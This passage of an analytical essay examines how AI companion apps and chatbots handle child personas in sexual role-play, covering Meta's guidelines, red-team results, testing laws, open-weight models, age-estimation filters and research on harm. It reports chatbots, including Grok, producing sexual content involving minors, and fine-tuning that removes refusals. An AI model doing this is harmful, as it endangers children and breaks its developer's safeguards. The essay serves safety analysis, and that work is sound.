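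Meta called the language an error, but that is hard to reconcile with the approvals and with a worked example, which someone had to write deliberately. The reviewers may not have read every example in the 200-page document, but that would mean nobody responsible for child safety had checked the pages about children. Markey also pointed out that the standards repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to children, although Meta says children may not use its platforms. He asked Meta for a copy of the document, and asked whether staff used it in developing the chatbots and in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults).

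At the end of August, Meta announced what its spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called "interim changes". According to The Decoder, Meta said its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would direct them to professional support where needed. Teenagers would also lose access to sexualised personas and be limited to characters meant for education and creativity. An adult could still ask a Meta chatbot to play a teenager in a romance.

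The next revision closed that gap on paper. Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were using to train the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the guidelines bar romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the AI to play one. They also prohibit content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse, as well as advice to minors about intimate physical contact. Chatbots may discuss abuse as a subject.

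This is the clearest rule in the table on romance, because it applies to adult users and does not require anyone to decide when a love scene becomes sexual. But it restricts writers, since a novelist could not rehearse the dialogue of two shy 15-year-olds by playing one of them. Its wording also may not cover some personas. A user who opened a chat with one of the childlike bots in the Brazilian case would not have needed to ask it to play a minor.

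Meta had also told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre a few weeks earlier that no Meta AI may present as under 18, which would make the revised rule's separate ban on romance with underage characters unnecessary. Perhaps the general ban applies to personas that people publish, and the romance rule to requests users make during a chat. Outsiders can only guess, because they know the revised guidelines only through a leaked excerpt.

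### Do the models comply?

Some of the most direct evidence also concerns Meta. In April 2025, before the leak, The Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's own assistant and with user-made bots. It found that both would engage in sexual conversation even when the user was supposedly underage or the bot was playing a minor. Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, and said that over 30 days sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to users under 18.

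That is one reply in 5,000, or an average of about one a year for a teenager who receives 100 replies a week. These replies don't occur at random, though. A teenager who starts a romantic scene may see several in an evening, while one who wants help with algebra will probably never see any. The figure also excludes adults, so it doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots played a child in a sexual scene with an adult user.

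Meta's own testers got much worse results. In February 2026 a witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company described internal red-teaming from June 2025, in which a chatbot product failed about two-thirds of the tests on child sexual exploitation. Meta replied that it never launched the product because the tests had raised concerns. If so, the testing worked as intended. Red-teamers try to make a system fail, so ordinary users would have seen fewer failures. Still, the public learned the figure only because a state sued, and the figure does not separate child personas from other kinds of exploitation.

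Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, gives the share of acceptable answers in a category that covers all sexual content about minors. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes child-safety tests that used both single messages and longer conversations. Neither card gives a separate result for conversations in which the model plays a child. A model could do well on such tests by refusing direct requests for sexual stories about minors, yet still produce such content in a role-play that starts innocently and turns sexual over an hour.

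Companies publish more about their safeguards than about how often these fail. Anthropic says in its *Child safety guidance for developers* that it trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise minors, monitors its services and reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added warnings and temporary suspensions to ChatGPT in November to interrupt harmful behaviour. These measures may well work, but a count of reports or suspensions would depend on how many people tried and how many the company caught, so it could rise while the model was getting safer.

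According to Tom's Guide, Google has conceded that it is hard to make Gemini follow its guidelines because people can talk to it in an unlimited number of ways. A journalist tried sexual conversations with the version of Gemini for teenagers and found gaps in its safeguards, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. That test, like most others, concerned the user's age rather than the character's. Common Sense Media found that some companions took part in sexual role-play about underage boys, which does concern the character, but the finding does not include a failure rate.

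A more useful test would use adult accounts and personas with a range of stated and apparent ages. Testers would continue each conversation for many turns and include harmless scenes, so that a model could not score well by refusing every child character. Three hundred conversations without a failure would be enough to make testers about 95% confident that the true failure rate for conversations of that kind was below 1%. But on a platform with millions of chats, even a rate well below 1% could mean thousands of failures.

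### Why outsiders struggle to run these tests

A tester who asks a companion app for a picture of its child persona may commit a crime if the app produces an abuse image. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that British law made AI tools difficult to test because testers could break the law by inadvertently creating such an image. This applied to developers as well as charities, so a company could not test whether its image generator could make CSAM without risking a crime.

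In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers of AI models, so that they could find weaknesses before criminals did. The testers could include AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF. The IWF had counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers create the defence.

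The scheme should help most with companion apps that send pictures. An authorised tester could ask a persona for an image and record whether the app refused, instead of stopping before making the request. It will make less difference to text, which carries little legal risk in Britain. In Canada and Australia, testers would need a defence for text as well.

The defence also will not help reporters or university researchers without authorisation, who face the same risk as before. They have found many of the failures so far. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, published in April 2026, asks legislators to set standards that distinguish research and accidental generation from malicious production. A general rule like this would protect more testers than a list of approved bodies, but it would also give offenders an excuse they could try to use.

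Contracts are another obstacle to outside testing. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits attempts to make its models produce harmful output without its prior authorisation. The companies have a fair reason for this, because a tester's messages look exactly like an abuser's, and any abuser could claim to be a tester. But these rules also let a company close the account of a critic who finds a fault. Immunity from prosecution in Britain does not oblige an American company to give testers access.

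Even a lawful test is hard for others to check. ParentsTogether Action could publish its transcripts in full because the conversations involved adult personas. A charity that recorded sexual replies from a child persona might break the law in several countries by posting them, so readers would have to trust its summary. Independent auditors could read the transcripts under supervision and publish only the counts and a description of how the testers behaved.

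### When the developer loses control of the model

A developer can enforce its usage policy because its model runs on computers that it or its partners control. Anthropic monitors the traffic from businesses that build on Claude and holds them responsible for safeguards against their own users. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that businesses attach an identifier for each user to their requests, which helps OpenAI trace abuse. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required its approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. This requirement may matter for character cards, because people often run them by connecting a chat program to a commercial model through an intermediary.

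The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 for teams that wanted to run and customise them on their own infrastructure. A companion platform that downloads one doesn't have to send conversations to the developer, so the developer can't see what the personas do and has no account to suspend.

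The licence determines whether the developer's rules bind the platform. OpenAI released those two models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict what people generate. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy that forbids the exploitation of children, so a platform that sold sexual role-play with child personas on Llama would be in breach. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to discover which model the platform was using, find the operator and sue, possibly in another country. A court order would not delete the copies that other people had already downloaded.

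The weights retain the developer's training, so an unmodified copy of the model should still refuse many of the same requests. But the platform can train the model further on its own examples, which can remove the refusals, intentionally or not. A small startup that tunes a model to be more affectionate may weaken the model's limits on child characters without testing for it. The platform then has to supply its own rules and filters, and the developer's policy is useful mainly as a template.

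App stores have some power over a platform whatever model it runs. Google makes developers of chatbot apps on its Play store responsible for ensuring that the apps do not generate content that may exploit or abuse children. Apple's review guidelines prohibit overtly sexual material and require apps with user-generated content to filter it and let people report it. Either company can remove an app, and a commercial companion service would then lose many of its customers. A card-sharing site that people open in a browser does not need an app store. If it also runs an open-weight model, the model's developer and the app stores have little power over it, and any outside pressure has to come from the law or from the companies that host the site and process its payments.

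## How can a system judge the age a persona appears to be?

Anyone who enforces a rule on minor personas first has to decide which personas are minors. Stated ages are often missing or unreliable, so the system usually has to estimate a persona's apparent age from other evidence.

Evidence of a persona's apparent age includes its role, its setting, its manner of speech and sometimes a picture and a voice. Each is weak on its own. A daughter can be any age, and a school has teachers as well as pupils. Short, simple sentences might come from a small child, someone learning English or a tired adult. Pictures are more direct, but many companions are drawings whose proportions follow an artistic style. An adult voice doesn't show that a character is an adult, since women have long voiced boys in cartoons.

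The clues can be conclusive when combined. For example, a daughter who complains about her spelling homework from the back seat of the car is almost certainly a child. For characters from existing fiction, there may also be evidence outside the chat, since the model's training data may include the age of a series' heroine, such as 15. Asking the persona its age is less useful, because the model may make up an age that nobody wrote for the character.

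### Three rules for conflicting evidence

The simplest rule is to trust the stated age. This is easy to apply and predictable, but it would treat a 300-year-old elf who has just lost his first baby tooth as an adult. A stricter rule is to use the youngest credible age, so a character counts as a minor if a sensible person could think they were one. A third rule is to weigh all the evidence and choose the age a reasonable observer would find most likely.

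| Character | Trust the stated age | Take the youngest credible reading | Weigh everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elf, stated age 300, who seems about six | Adult | Minor | Minor |
| A student, stated age 20, who is small and shy and lives with her parents | Adult | Minor | Adult |
| A boy with no stated age who is worried about a spelling test | No answer | Minor | Minor |
| A cashier with no stated age who is saving for a first car | No answer | Minor | Unclear |

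Treating a persona as the youngest age it could credibly be misses few minors, but it mistakes many young adults for minors, and 18–25 was the most common stated age band among popular personas on Character.AI. Weighing all the evidence of age is fairer to young adults, but it doesn't settle cases such as a cashier persona who could be 16 or 23.

When a character's age is unclear, the system should decide how to treat the character based on how much harm a mistake would do. If a scene is about a cashier whose car breaks down on the way to the beach, the system doesn't need to know how old he is. If the scene is sexual, treating a minor as an adult produces sexual content about a child, while the opposite mistake denies an adult user one scene. The best approach is probably to weigh all the evidence and, in sexual scenes, to treat the character as a minor when serious doubt remains. An adult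 age that someone supplies only after the system has raised a doubt should carry very little weight.

### Legal tests of apparent age

Laws about real performers can rely on a recorded date of birth, but a persona doesn't have one, so legislators have written tests for fictional children based on how old the character appears to be.

Britain's test for drawings and other non-photographic images comes closest to weighing all the features together. Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, an image can count as one of a child if the "predominant impression" is of a child, even if some of the physical characteristics are not a child's. A drawing with a child's face and an adult's figure can therefore qualify. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, applies the Act to computer-generated images, manga and cartoons. But the test concerns what an image conveys,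 so it offers little guidance on judging age from a character's words.

Texas has a narrower test for computer-generated pictures. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1621*, in force since September 2025, covers a character only if it appears to be under 18 and is "virtually indistinguishable from an actual child" to a reasonable person. The second condition is about realism rather than age, so a cartoon toddler fails it, though a separate Texas offence covers cartoons. A platform that borrowed the bill's wording for its own rules would exempt nearly every drawn persona and all text.

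The Texas law also requires finer judgements than whether someone is under 18. Penalties rise if the generated child appears to be under 10, and defendants have a defence if they are no more than two years older than the child. If the defendant is 19, a court would have to decide whether the generated child, who has no real age, is 16 or 17. Nobody can reliably tell those ages apart by looking, even in real teenagers.

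A proposal in the House of Lords would have allowed much more evidence. In December 2025 Baroness Bertin moved an amendment to the law on indecent photographs, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. It would have covered a person who "appears to be or is implied to be a child". Either would have been enough, so a description could have made the difference even when the performer looked adult. In that respect the amendment resembles the youngest credible reading. In deciding what a picture implied, courts could have considered:

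- how someone had described the image, inside it or elsewhere
- any accompanying sounds
- the narrative, if the image was part of a series
- the setting, and the conduct and appearance of the people shown

Bertin's list suits a companion app well. The description corresponds to the persona's profile, the sounds to its voice and the narrative to the chat history. Her list is also the only one of the three tests that expressly lets evidence build up over a series. However, she was mainly concerned with pornography in which adults play children, and the role-play offence that Parliament later passed is narrower.

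### xAI's guidance on the word "teenage"

xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, has taken almost the opposite approach to doubtful cases. The company publishes the instructions for its chatbot Grok on its SpaceXAI page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. One line concerns the words "teenage" and "girl", which, it tells the model, do "not necessarily imply underage". Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, quotes the line, and the same wording appears in a copy of the instructions that a GitHub user, pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted in December 2025.

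Salvaggio presents the line as guidance for generating images, but in the copy it appears in a general list about answering users, under advice to "assume good intent" and avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence.

The line is literally true, since people of 18 and 19 are teenagers and many people call adult women girls. A model that treated every mention of a teenager as a warning sign would be useless for writing school plays or reporting on youth football. But five of the seven teenage years fall below 18, so the word "teenager" in a sexual request is a reason to doubt that the character is an adult. Under xAI's guidance, the model in effect assumes the oldest credible age. The guidance also makes the character's age depend on the user's good faith, but a user who means no harm can still describe a character any reader would take for 15.

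Salvaggio argues that the line may lead Grok to treat prompts containing these words as exempt from its ban on abuse material. He also suggests that naming the words could increase the model's focus on them, just as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Both effects are plausible, but he did not test for them. xAI could do so by comparing Grok's replies with and without the line.

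The images that caused an outcry in early January 2026 don't settle the matter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), Grok published pictures of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against xAI's policy. But the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) against the company calls the button for editing photographs a key driver of non-consensual intimate images on X. When a user uploads a photograph of a real child, the evidence of age is in the picture, and the prompt need not include the word "teenage".

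More courts may now examine choices like this one. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that Virginia and Oregon sued the companies on 23 November under consumer-protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*, reports that New Mexico has brought a similar case.

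Grok's instructions also put no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, so much depends on the age the model assigns to a character. In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, warned that a company without a hard line faces "more gray areas".

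### Single messages and whole conversations

Many filters check one message at a time, which is fast and takes little computing power but works badly for apparent age. For example, a persona called Robin might be presented as a neighbour with no stated age. On Monday Robin mentions a maths test. On Wednesday Robin has to ask permission to stay out past nine, and on Friday a form teacher confiscates Robin's phone. The first two details could fit a university student in a strict household, but the form teacher makes it clear that Robin is at school. If the user starts a romance on Saturday, that day's messages may contain no clue to Robin's age, and a filter that reads them alone would have no basis for flagging them.

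Conversations can also drift without any such plan. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes a companion for young users that moved into adult content over extended conversations. In that case the content changed rather than the character's age, but a check on the opening messages would miss either change.

The remedy is to check the whole session and any earlier sessions the app remembers. The model already processes earlier messages to reply, so an automatic check during the chat need not expose them to anyone new. Users lose more privacy when the platform stores a separate copy for checking or an employee reads it, because a full transcript of an intimate chat reveals far more than one flagged sentence. Reviewing chats can also harm staff. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

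A platform could store only a running estimate of the character's age and a few words on the reasons for it, and delete the estimate when the user deletes the chat. It could also show reviewers only the suspicious passages, but a reviewer who sees only Saturday's messages has the same limited view as the single-message filter and can't tell whether the flag is right. Someone has to read enough of the chat to judge it fairly, so the best way to protect privacy is to send fewer chats to human reviewers.

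### How many flags would be wrong?

When violations are rare, a filter with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the chats it flags. Suppose a platform hosts a million chats, and 0.5% of them break its rule against sexual content with minor personas. If its filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other chats, it will flag 4,750 chats that break the rule and 19,900 that don't.

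Of 1 million chats, 5,000 are violations, and the filter catches 4,750 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 995,000 chats, or 19,900. Only about 19% of the 24,650 flagged chats are violations. Harmless chats outnumber violations 199 to 1, so even a 2% error rate on harmless chats produces most of the flags.

The platform can do much better if it checks a character's age only in sexual conversations, where this rule applies. Suppose 10% of conversations are sexual and include all the violations.

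| | Check every chat | Check only sexual chats |
|---|---|---|
| Chats checked for age | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations caught | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Other chats wrongly flagged | 19,900 | 1,900 |
| Total flagged | 24,650 | 6,650 |
| Share of flags that are violations | 19% | 71% |

The filter now skips 900,000 non-sexual conversations, on topics such as dragons, homework and the death of a dog, but it is no more accurate than before. It would not flag the woman who rehearses bad news with a persona of her nephew, however young he seems, unless the conversation turned sexual.

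The improvement depends on some generous assumptions. An earlier filter has to find the sexual chats, and if it found only 90% of them, the platform would catch 4,275 violations instead of 4,750. Young adult characters are also probably more common in romance than elsewhere, so the age classifier might make more mistakes there. If it wrongly flagged 6% of the sexual chats that weren't violations, the share of correct flags would fall from 71% to 45%. On a companion app where 60% of chats were sexual, that share would be 29% even at the original error rate, because the earlier filter would exclude far fewer chats.

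Violations may also be rarer among sexual content than the 5% in this example. Baltimore's complaint cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days and that 23,000 of them, or just under 0.8%, appeared to show children. The same invented filter would correctly flag 21,850 images and wrongly flag 59,540, so 27% of its flags would be right. Pictures on a social network are different from chats with a companion, but limiting a check to sexual material may still leave most of its flags wrong.

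Such estimates also depend on which ages and images the researchers count. Lawfare reports that AI Forensics, a French non-profit, separately found that 2% of Grok's images showed people who appeared to be "18 years old or younger". That group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and the percentage is of all the images, not only the sexualised ones, so it can't confirm or contradict the lower figure.

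A flag that is right one time in five, or even seven times in ten, is a good reason to look closer, but it is not enough to close someone's account or report them to the police.

### Accuracy, and who gets misjudged

No developer seems to have published error rates for estimating the apparent age of generated faces or of characters in text. Kieserman and colleagues checked only how well their language model extracted stated ages, a much easier task.

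The best evidence comes from tests on photographs of real people. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from a face. On one large set of visa photographs, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Newer programs may be better, but a program with an average error of that size cannot reliably distinguish 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds. The errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

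Generated faces raise a further problem because they have no true age. Testers can check a program's estimate for a visa photograph against the applicant's date of birth, but for a persona they can only compare it with human observers' estimates. If half the observers see a girl of 16 and half see a woman of 20, neither answer from the program is an error in the usual sense. A useful test would report how often the observers agreed with each other as well as how often the program's estimates matched theirs.

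British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age before selling them alcohol. A platform could similarly treat every persona who looks under 25 as a possible minor and keep it out of sexual scenes. But a persona can't prove its age with a driving licence as a 23-year-old shopper can, so the rule would also exclude all young adult characters.

Some of these mistakes affect real people. A 30-year-old woman with a condition that limits growth might make a persona that looks like her, or read a love story about someone with her build. A system that treats short stature as a sign of childhood would classify that story as sexual content about a child. Adults with intellectual disabilities face a similar problem if a system counts simple speech, a support worker or living with parents as evidence of youth, because these details show that someone needs help but are weak evidence of their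 age.

Platforms can reduce these errors by giving little weight to height, disability or care needs unless other evidence also suggests that the character is a child. They can also test their filters on adult characters with these traits and publish the error rate for each group. The overall error rate could be 2% even if the rate for characters with dwarfism were 40%, because such characters are rare.

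Stylised art is harder to judge fairly. A filter trained on photographs may mistake many adult anime characters for children. Exempting all drawings would be wrong, and legally risky in Britain, where the predominant-impression test covers them. Regular manga readers may judge a character's age differently from people who have never read it, so a platform could ask both groups about a sample of disputed characters. If both groups see a child, the platform should treat the character as one, whatever the style. If only the newcomers do, the filter probably needs correcting.

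An adult whose own likeness is rejected can prove her age if the platform allows appeals, but the creator of an invented character has no such proof to offer. The platform can still have a person review the decision and explain in general terms how it judges age, without publishing the cues its filter uses.

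## Do fictional child personas lead to harm to real children?

A strict filter for child personas will mistake some young adult characters for minors. How many of these mistakes a platform should accept depends partly on whether sexual role-play with a child persona makes some users more likely to abuse children. If it does, the filter protects children who have never used the app. Otherwise, the platform needs other reasons for the filter. The evidence is too weak to settle the question, and most of it concerns pictures and dolls rather than conversation.

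### Rehearsal, substitution or no effect

Some people expect role-play to cause harm by acting as rehearsal. They think the user gets used to the idea of sex with a child, comes to believe that children can agree to it, and eventually wants something more real. Others expect a benefit because role-play could act as a substitute, letting someone attracted to children find satisfaction without a victim and leave real children alone. Role-play may also reflect what people already want without changing what they do.

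| | When someone starts using the persona | When the service closes | Compared with other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rehearsal** | Their risk of offending rises | Risk falls | Users offend more |
| **Substitution** | Their risk falls | Risk rises | Users may still offend more |
| **No effect** | Their risk stays the same | Risk stays the same | Users may still offend more |

A simple comparison between users and other people proves little, for the reason given in the last column. Suppose that ten in every thousand users would abuse a child whatever they did online, and that one in every thousand other adults would. Users would then be ten times as likely to offend, even if the persona had no effect on any of them.

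The effect may also differ between people. If role-play led five users in a thousand to abuse a child and kept five others from doing so, a study that measured only the total number of abusers would find no effect.

Both sides can appeal to a theory from the psychologist Michael Seto, who argues that a sexual offence usually needs both a motive, such as attraction to children, and something that makes it easier to act on, such as drink, an antisocial personality or time alone with a child. In *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) explain that fiction might strengthen the attraction and supply excuses, or it might relieve the attraction and leave the person with less reason to look for a child. Some people attracted to children say they avoid masturbation to keep their risk down, while others say they use fantasy to cope.

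### Pornography and crime in the Czech Republic

The main evidence for substitution across a whole population comes from the Czech Republic. The communist government banned all pornography, but it spread quickly after the 1989 revolution, and possessing child pornography was legal until at least 2007. A study published in 2011 compared police figures from about 15 years before the revolution with figures from the 18 years after it.

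Reported child sexual abuse dropped sharply after 1989, climbed to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Reported rape rose briefly, then returned to its old level. Robbery and non-sexual murder increased, so the fall in child sexual abuse was not part of a general fall in crime. The researchers concluded that child pornography probably substitutes for abuse and suggested that artificial material might do the same.

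Their data can't support that conclusion. Reported child abuse had been declining since the early 1970s, when the ban was in full force. The researchers had no figures for how much child pornography circulated, and used magazine sales and internet access as rough guides to pornography in general. A revolution also changes how the police work and how willing victims are to talk to them. The researchers attributed the rise in the late 1990s mainly to a government effort against child prostitution. If they are right, reported abuse depends heavily on what the police are looking for.

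Kingston and Malamuth (2011) criticised the study's reliance on national totals in *Problems with aggregate data and the importance of individual differences*. A total can't show whether the people who used the material were the ones who offended less. A few men might have watched child abuse material and become more dangerous while the national figure fell for unrelated reasons. The Czech figures are reasonable evidence that legalising pornography did not cause a large, lasting rise in reported abuse, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of child material in particular.

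### Childlike dolls and fictional material

Childlike sex dolls are closer to role-play than pictures are, because the owner takes part in the scene. *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) surveyed 85 men who owned such a doll and 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no doll. Both groups came from online forums and answered anonymously.

The two groups reported similar histories of offending. Of the 74 owners who answered the question, 15 said that since turning 18 they had had sexual contact with someone under 16, compared with 16 of 102 non-owners. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The question also covered the men's whole adult lives, so some owners may have offended before buying a doll.

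The researchers then asked the men to read hypothetical abuse scenarios and rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to do the same. Owners averaged 1.42 and non-owners 2.05, which fits substitution. But only 79 men answered these questions, and the researchers knew of no work linking the scale to actual offending. Owners expected to enjoy abuse less than non-owners did in a simple comparison, but more when the researchers put 20 characteristics into one statistical model. A model with that many predictors and fewer than 80 men can easily produce such a reversal, so these results are weak evidence in either direction.

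Doll owners also have a reason to give reassuring answers while legislators debate whether to ban dolls. Even so, only one of the 85 mentioned preventing offending as a reason for owning a doll. Others mentioned photography, hobbies and non-sexual closeness.

In *Child-like sex dolls*, Desbuleux and Fuss (2024) reviewed the few studies on the subject. In one survey, owners attracted to children reported less compulsive sexual behaviour since they began using a doll, and a few reported less interest in real children. In another, mostly of people affected by Germany's ban on such dolls, a minority said losing this outlet had made them more likely to offend. The reviewers conclude that current data do not indicate a higher risk, but that only long-term studies could establish cause and effect.

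Unlike a doll, a chatbot also replies to its user. Harper and Lievesley did not ask whether any of the dolls contained AI, but they raised the possibility that a robot that seemed to consent could strengthen its owner's belief that children can consent. A chatbot could seem to consent more convincingly than any doll, so the reassuring findings about dolls may not apply to personas.

Written stories are the closest comparison to a text persona. Lievesley and colleagues found a lack of data on how people attracted to children use fiction of any kind, so they used research on adult pornography instead, which has produced conflicting findings. Some of that research links pornography to sexual aggression only in men already disposed to such aggression.

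None of these studies followed people who talk to sexualised child personas. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) suggest in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that chatbots could make such material more emotionally engaging, but they offer no data on the effect. A good study would record people's behaviour before they began using a persona, follow them for years, and check their accounts against police records. It would also have to be much larger than the doll study, which had 205 participants. If 1% of comparable non-users offended during the study, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% among users.

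### People who view abuse images

The most alarming figures come from people who look for real abuse images. In *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues placed a survey on search engines for the dark web, a part of the internet where people can browse and publish anonymously. Anyone who typed a term used only to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) saw a link to the survey instead of results. Of the 1,546 people in the final analysis, 42% said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM, and 10% said they did so weekly or nearly every time. Fifty-eight percent had feared that viewing it might lead them to commit a sexual act against someone.

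The police haven't caught most of these respondents, and child-protection services should take their answers seriously. But the answers don't show that the images caused respondents to seek contact, because everyone in the analysis viewed CSAM and there was no comparison group. Daily viewers were more likely to have sought contact than occasional viewers (61% versus 23%), but a strong sexual interest in children could lead to both frequent viewing and seeking contact.

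The answers about duration fit escalation less well. Among people who had been viewing for up to four weeks, 29% had sought contact. The figure was 52% for those who had been viewing for one to six months and 47% for those who had been doing so for five years or more. If viewing steadily pushed people towards children, the share should have gone on rising. (People whom the police had arrested would be missing, though, and they may have been the most dangerous.)

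More than 108,000 people opened the survey, and the page offered a separate one for those who felt no need for help, so the respondents may also have been more worried about themselves than most viewers. The researchers did not ask for anyone's age, so some respondents may have been teenagers, for whom contact with "children" could mean contact with people their own age.

Insoll and colleagues describe earlier research that is just as hard to interpret. In a review that combined many studies, 12% of people caught with CSAM had an official record of a contact offence against a child, while 55% admitted to one when researchers asked. Many of those offences could have happened before the person viewed any CSAM. More importantly, all these people had sought images of real children. Someone who keeps strictly to fiction may be unwilling to involve real children, or may be at an early stage of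 the same path.

### What the IWF and the National Crime Agency say

British child-protection bodies are much more confident. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) states in its summary that AI-generated CSAM "increases the risk of contact offending", but in its body it states that realistic synthetic material "may increase the risk of escalation". The evidence supports only the more cautious wording.

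The charity cites Ó Ciardha and colleagues for that claim, but their position paper contains no new data. They describe two plausible routes into offending. People who watch more and more extreme legal pornography may move on to synthetic abuse images, and people who have so far resisted an attraction to children may decide that AI material is a safe exception. They admit that little evidence directly links such excuses to offending.

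The charity's other main evidence is the dark-web survey. The charity quotes figures from a 2021 report, in which 37% of 5,171 respondents had sought contact with a child, and says that Insoll and colleagues' results reinforce them. Both sets of figures come from the same survey project, so the later ones don't independently confirm the earlier ones, and neither set concerned AI material.

The Internet Watch Foundation's claim that there is no evidence that AI abuse images reduce harm is better supported. However, this lack of evidence doesn't show that the images lead users to abuse real children.

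Britain's National Crime Agency makes the same claim. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), Helen Rance, a deputy director at the agency, says that AI-generated material "fuels and escalates offending", but she cites no study there. She also says that police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse. That figure covers all such offences, not just those involving AI-generated material.

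Police officers may well know things that researchers don't, because they read suspects' messages and see what is on their computers. But they only meet people who have come to their attention, and an investigator who finds AI images on an abuser's laptop can't tell whether the abuse would have happened without them. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, a study of press reports, shows how warnings of escalation reach the public. They came from people including a prosecutor, the director of a centre for survivors and an offender whose whole collection was computer-generated or cartoon material. The offender said he could imagine himself going on to abuse children. His fear is a good reason to offer him treatment, but he can't know what he would have become without the collection.

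### Harms that don't depend on causation

Some harms to real children happen whether or not anyone goes on to commit another offence, and the clearest is the use of a child's likeness. In December 2025 the IWF's analysts found 202 custom image models on one dark-web forum, some of which offenders had built to reproduce known abuse victims, child actors or young athletes. Offenders are still generating new pictures of one survivor, whom the charity calls Olivia and who is now in her twenties, from images of abuse she suffered between the ages of three and eight. A persona with a real child's face wrongs that child even if its user does nothing further. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) notes that sexual imagery of children is the only kind of generated likeness that some legal systems criminalise even when someone only stores and views it in private.

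Training data can harm children too. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that LAION-5B, a widely used collection of captioned pictures, contained links to CSAM, and that early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included some illegal material. A model trained on such data may draw on images of real children being abused, even when it generates a picture of an invented child.

Minors who use the service may receive sexual content and can also break the law themselves. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), a briefing for British lawyers who represent children, warns that young people may make illegal images without realizing it, and that some young suspects may have been coerced.

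Realistic pictures also take up investigators' time, and a real child may wait longer for help while officers try to trace one who doesn't exist. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that companies do not always say whether an image they report was AI-generated. Text is less of a problem, unless a company reports every chat its filter flags, leaving police with large numbers of fictional chats to review.

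These harms make a strong case against companion apps that produce sexual pictures of children, as the site the IWF investigated in 2025 did. They hardly apply to an adult's text conversation with an invented child. Anyone who objects to that conversation has to rely on the uncertain causal evidence or a moral argument.

### Is it wrong even if nobody gets hurt?

In *Robots, Rape, and Representation* (2017), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses robots that look like women and can refuse sex so that users can act out a rape. He argues that sex with such a robot represents the rape of a woman. He thinks building one may encourage real rapes, and that it is also wrong because it expresses disrespect for women and because enjoying the simulated rape reveals a serious defect of character.

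Sparrow's argument applies readily to child personas. A sexual scene with one represents the abuse of a child even if the persona seems willing, since no child can consent. The usual objection is that novels represent abuse too, but Sparrow criticizes the character of people who enjoy the act, and a survivor who writes about what happened to her doesn't enjoy it in that way.

A better reply is that some people never chose their attraction to children. A man who turns to fiction because he is determined never to touch a child may be showing restraint, and it seems harsh to treat his use of fiction as proof of bad character. This is a much stronger defense of him than of a company that sells the same scene to anyone who pays.

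In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017), the legal philosopher John Danaher tentatively argued that the law should punish people who act out child sexual abuse with a robot. He suggested that the law may sometimes punish wrong conduct even if it harms nobody else, and that this conduct is wrong because someone who does it either wants to abuse a real child or is disturbingly indifferent to what the act means.

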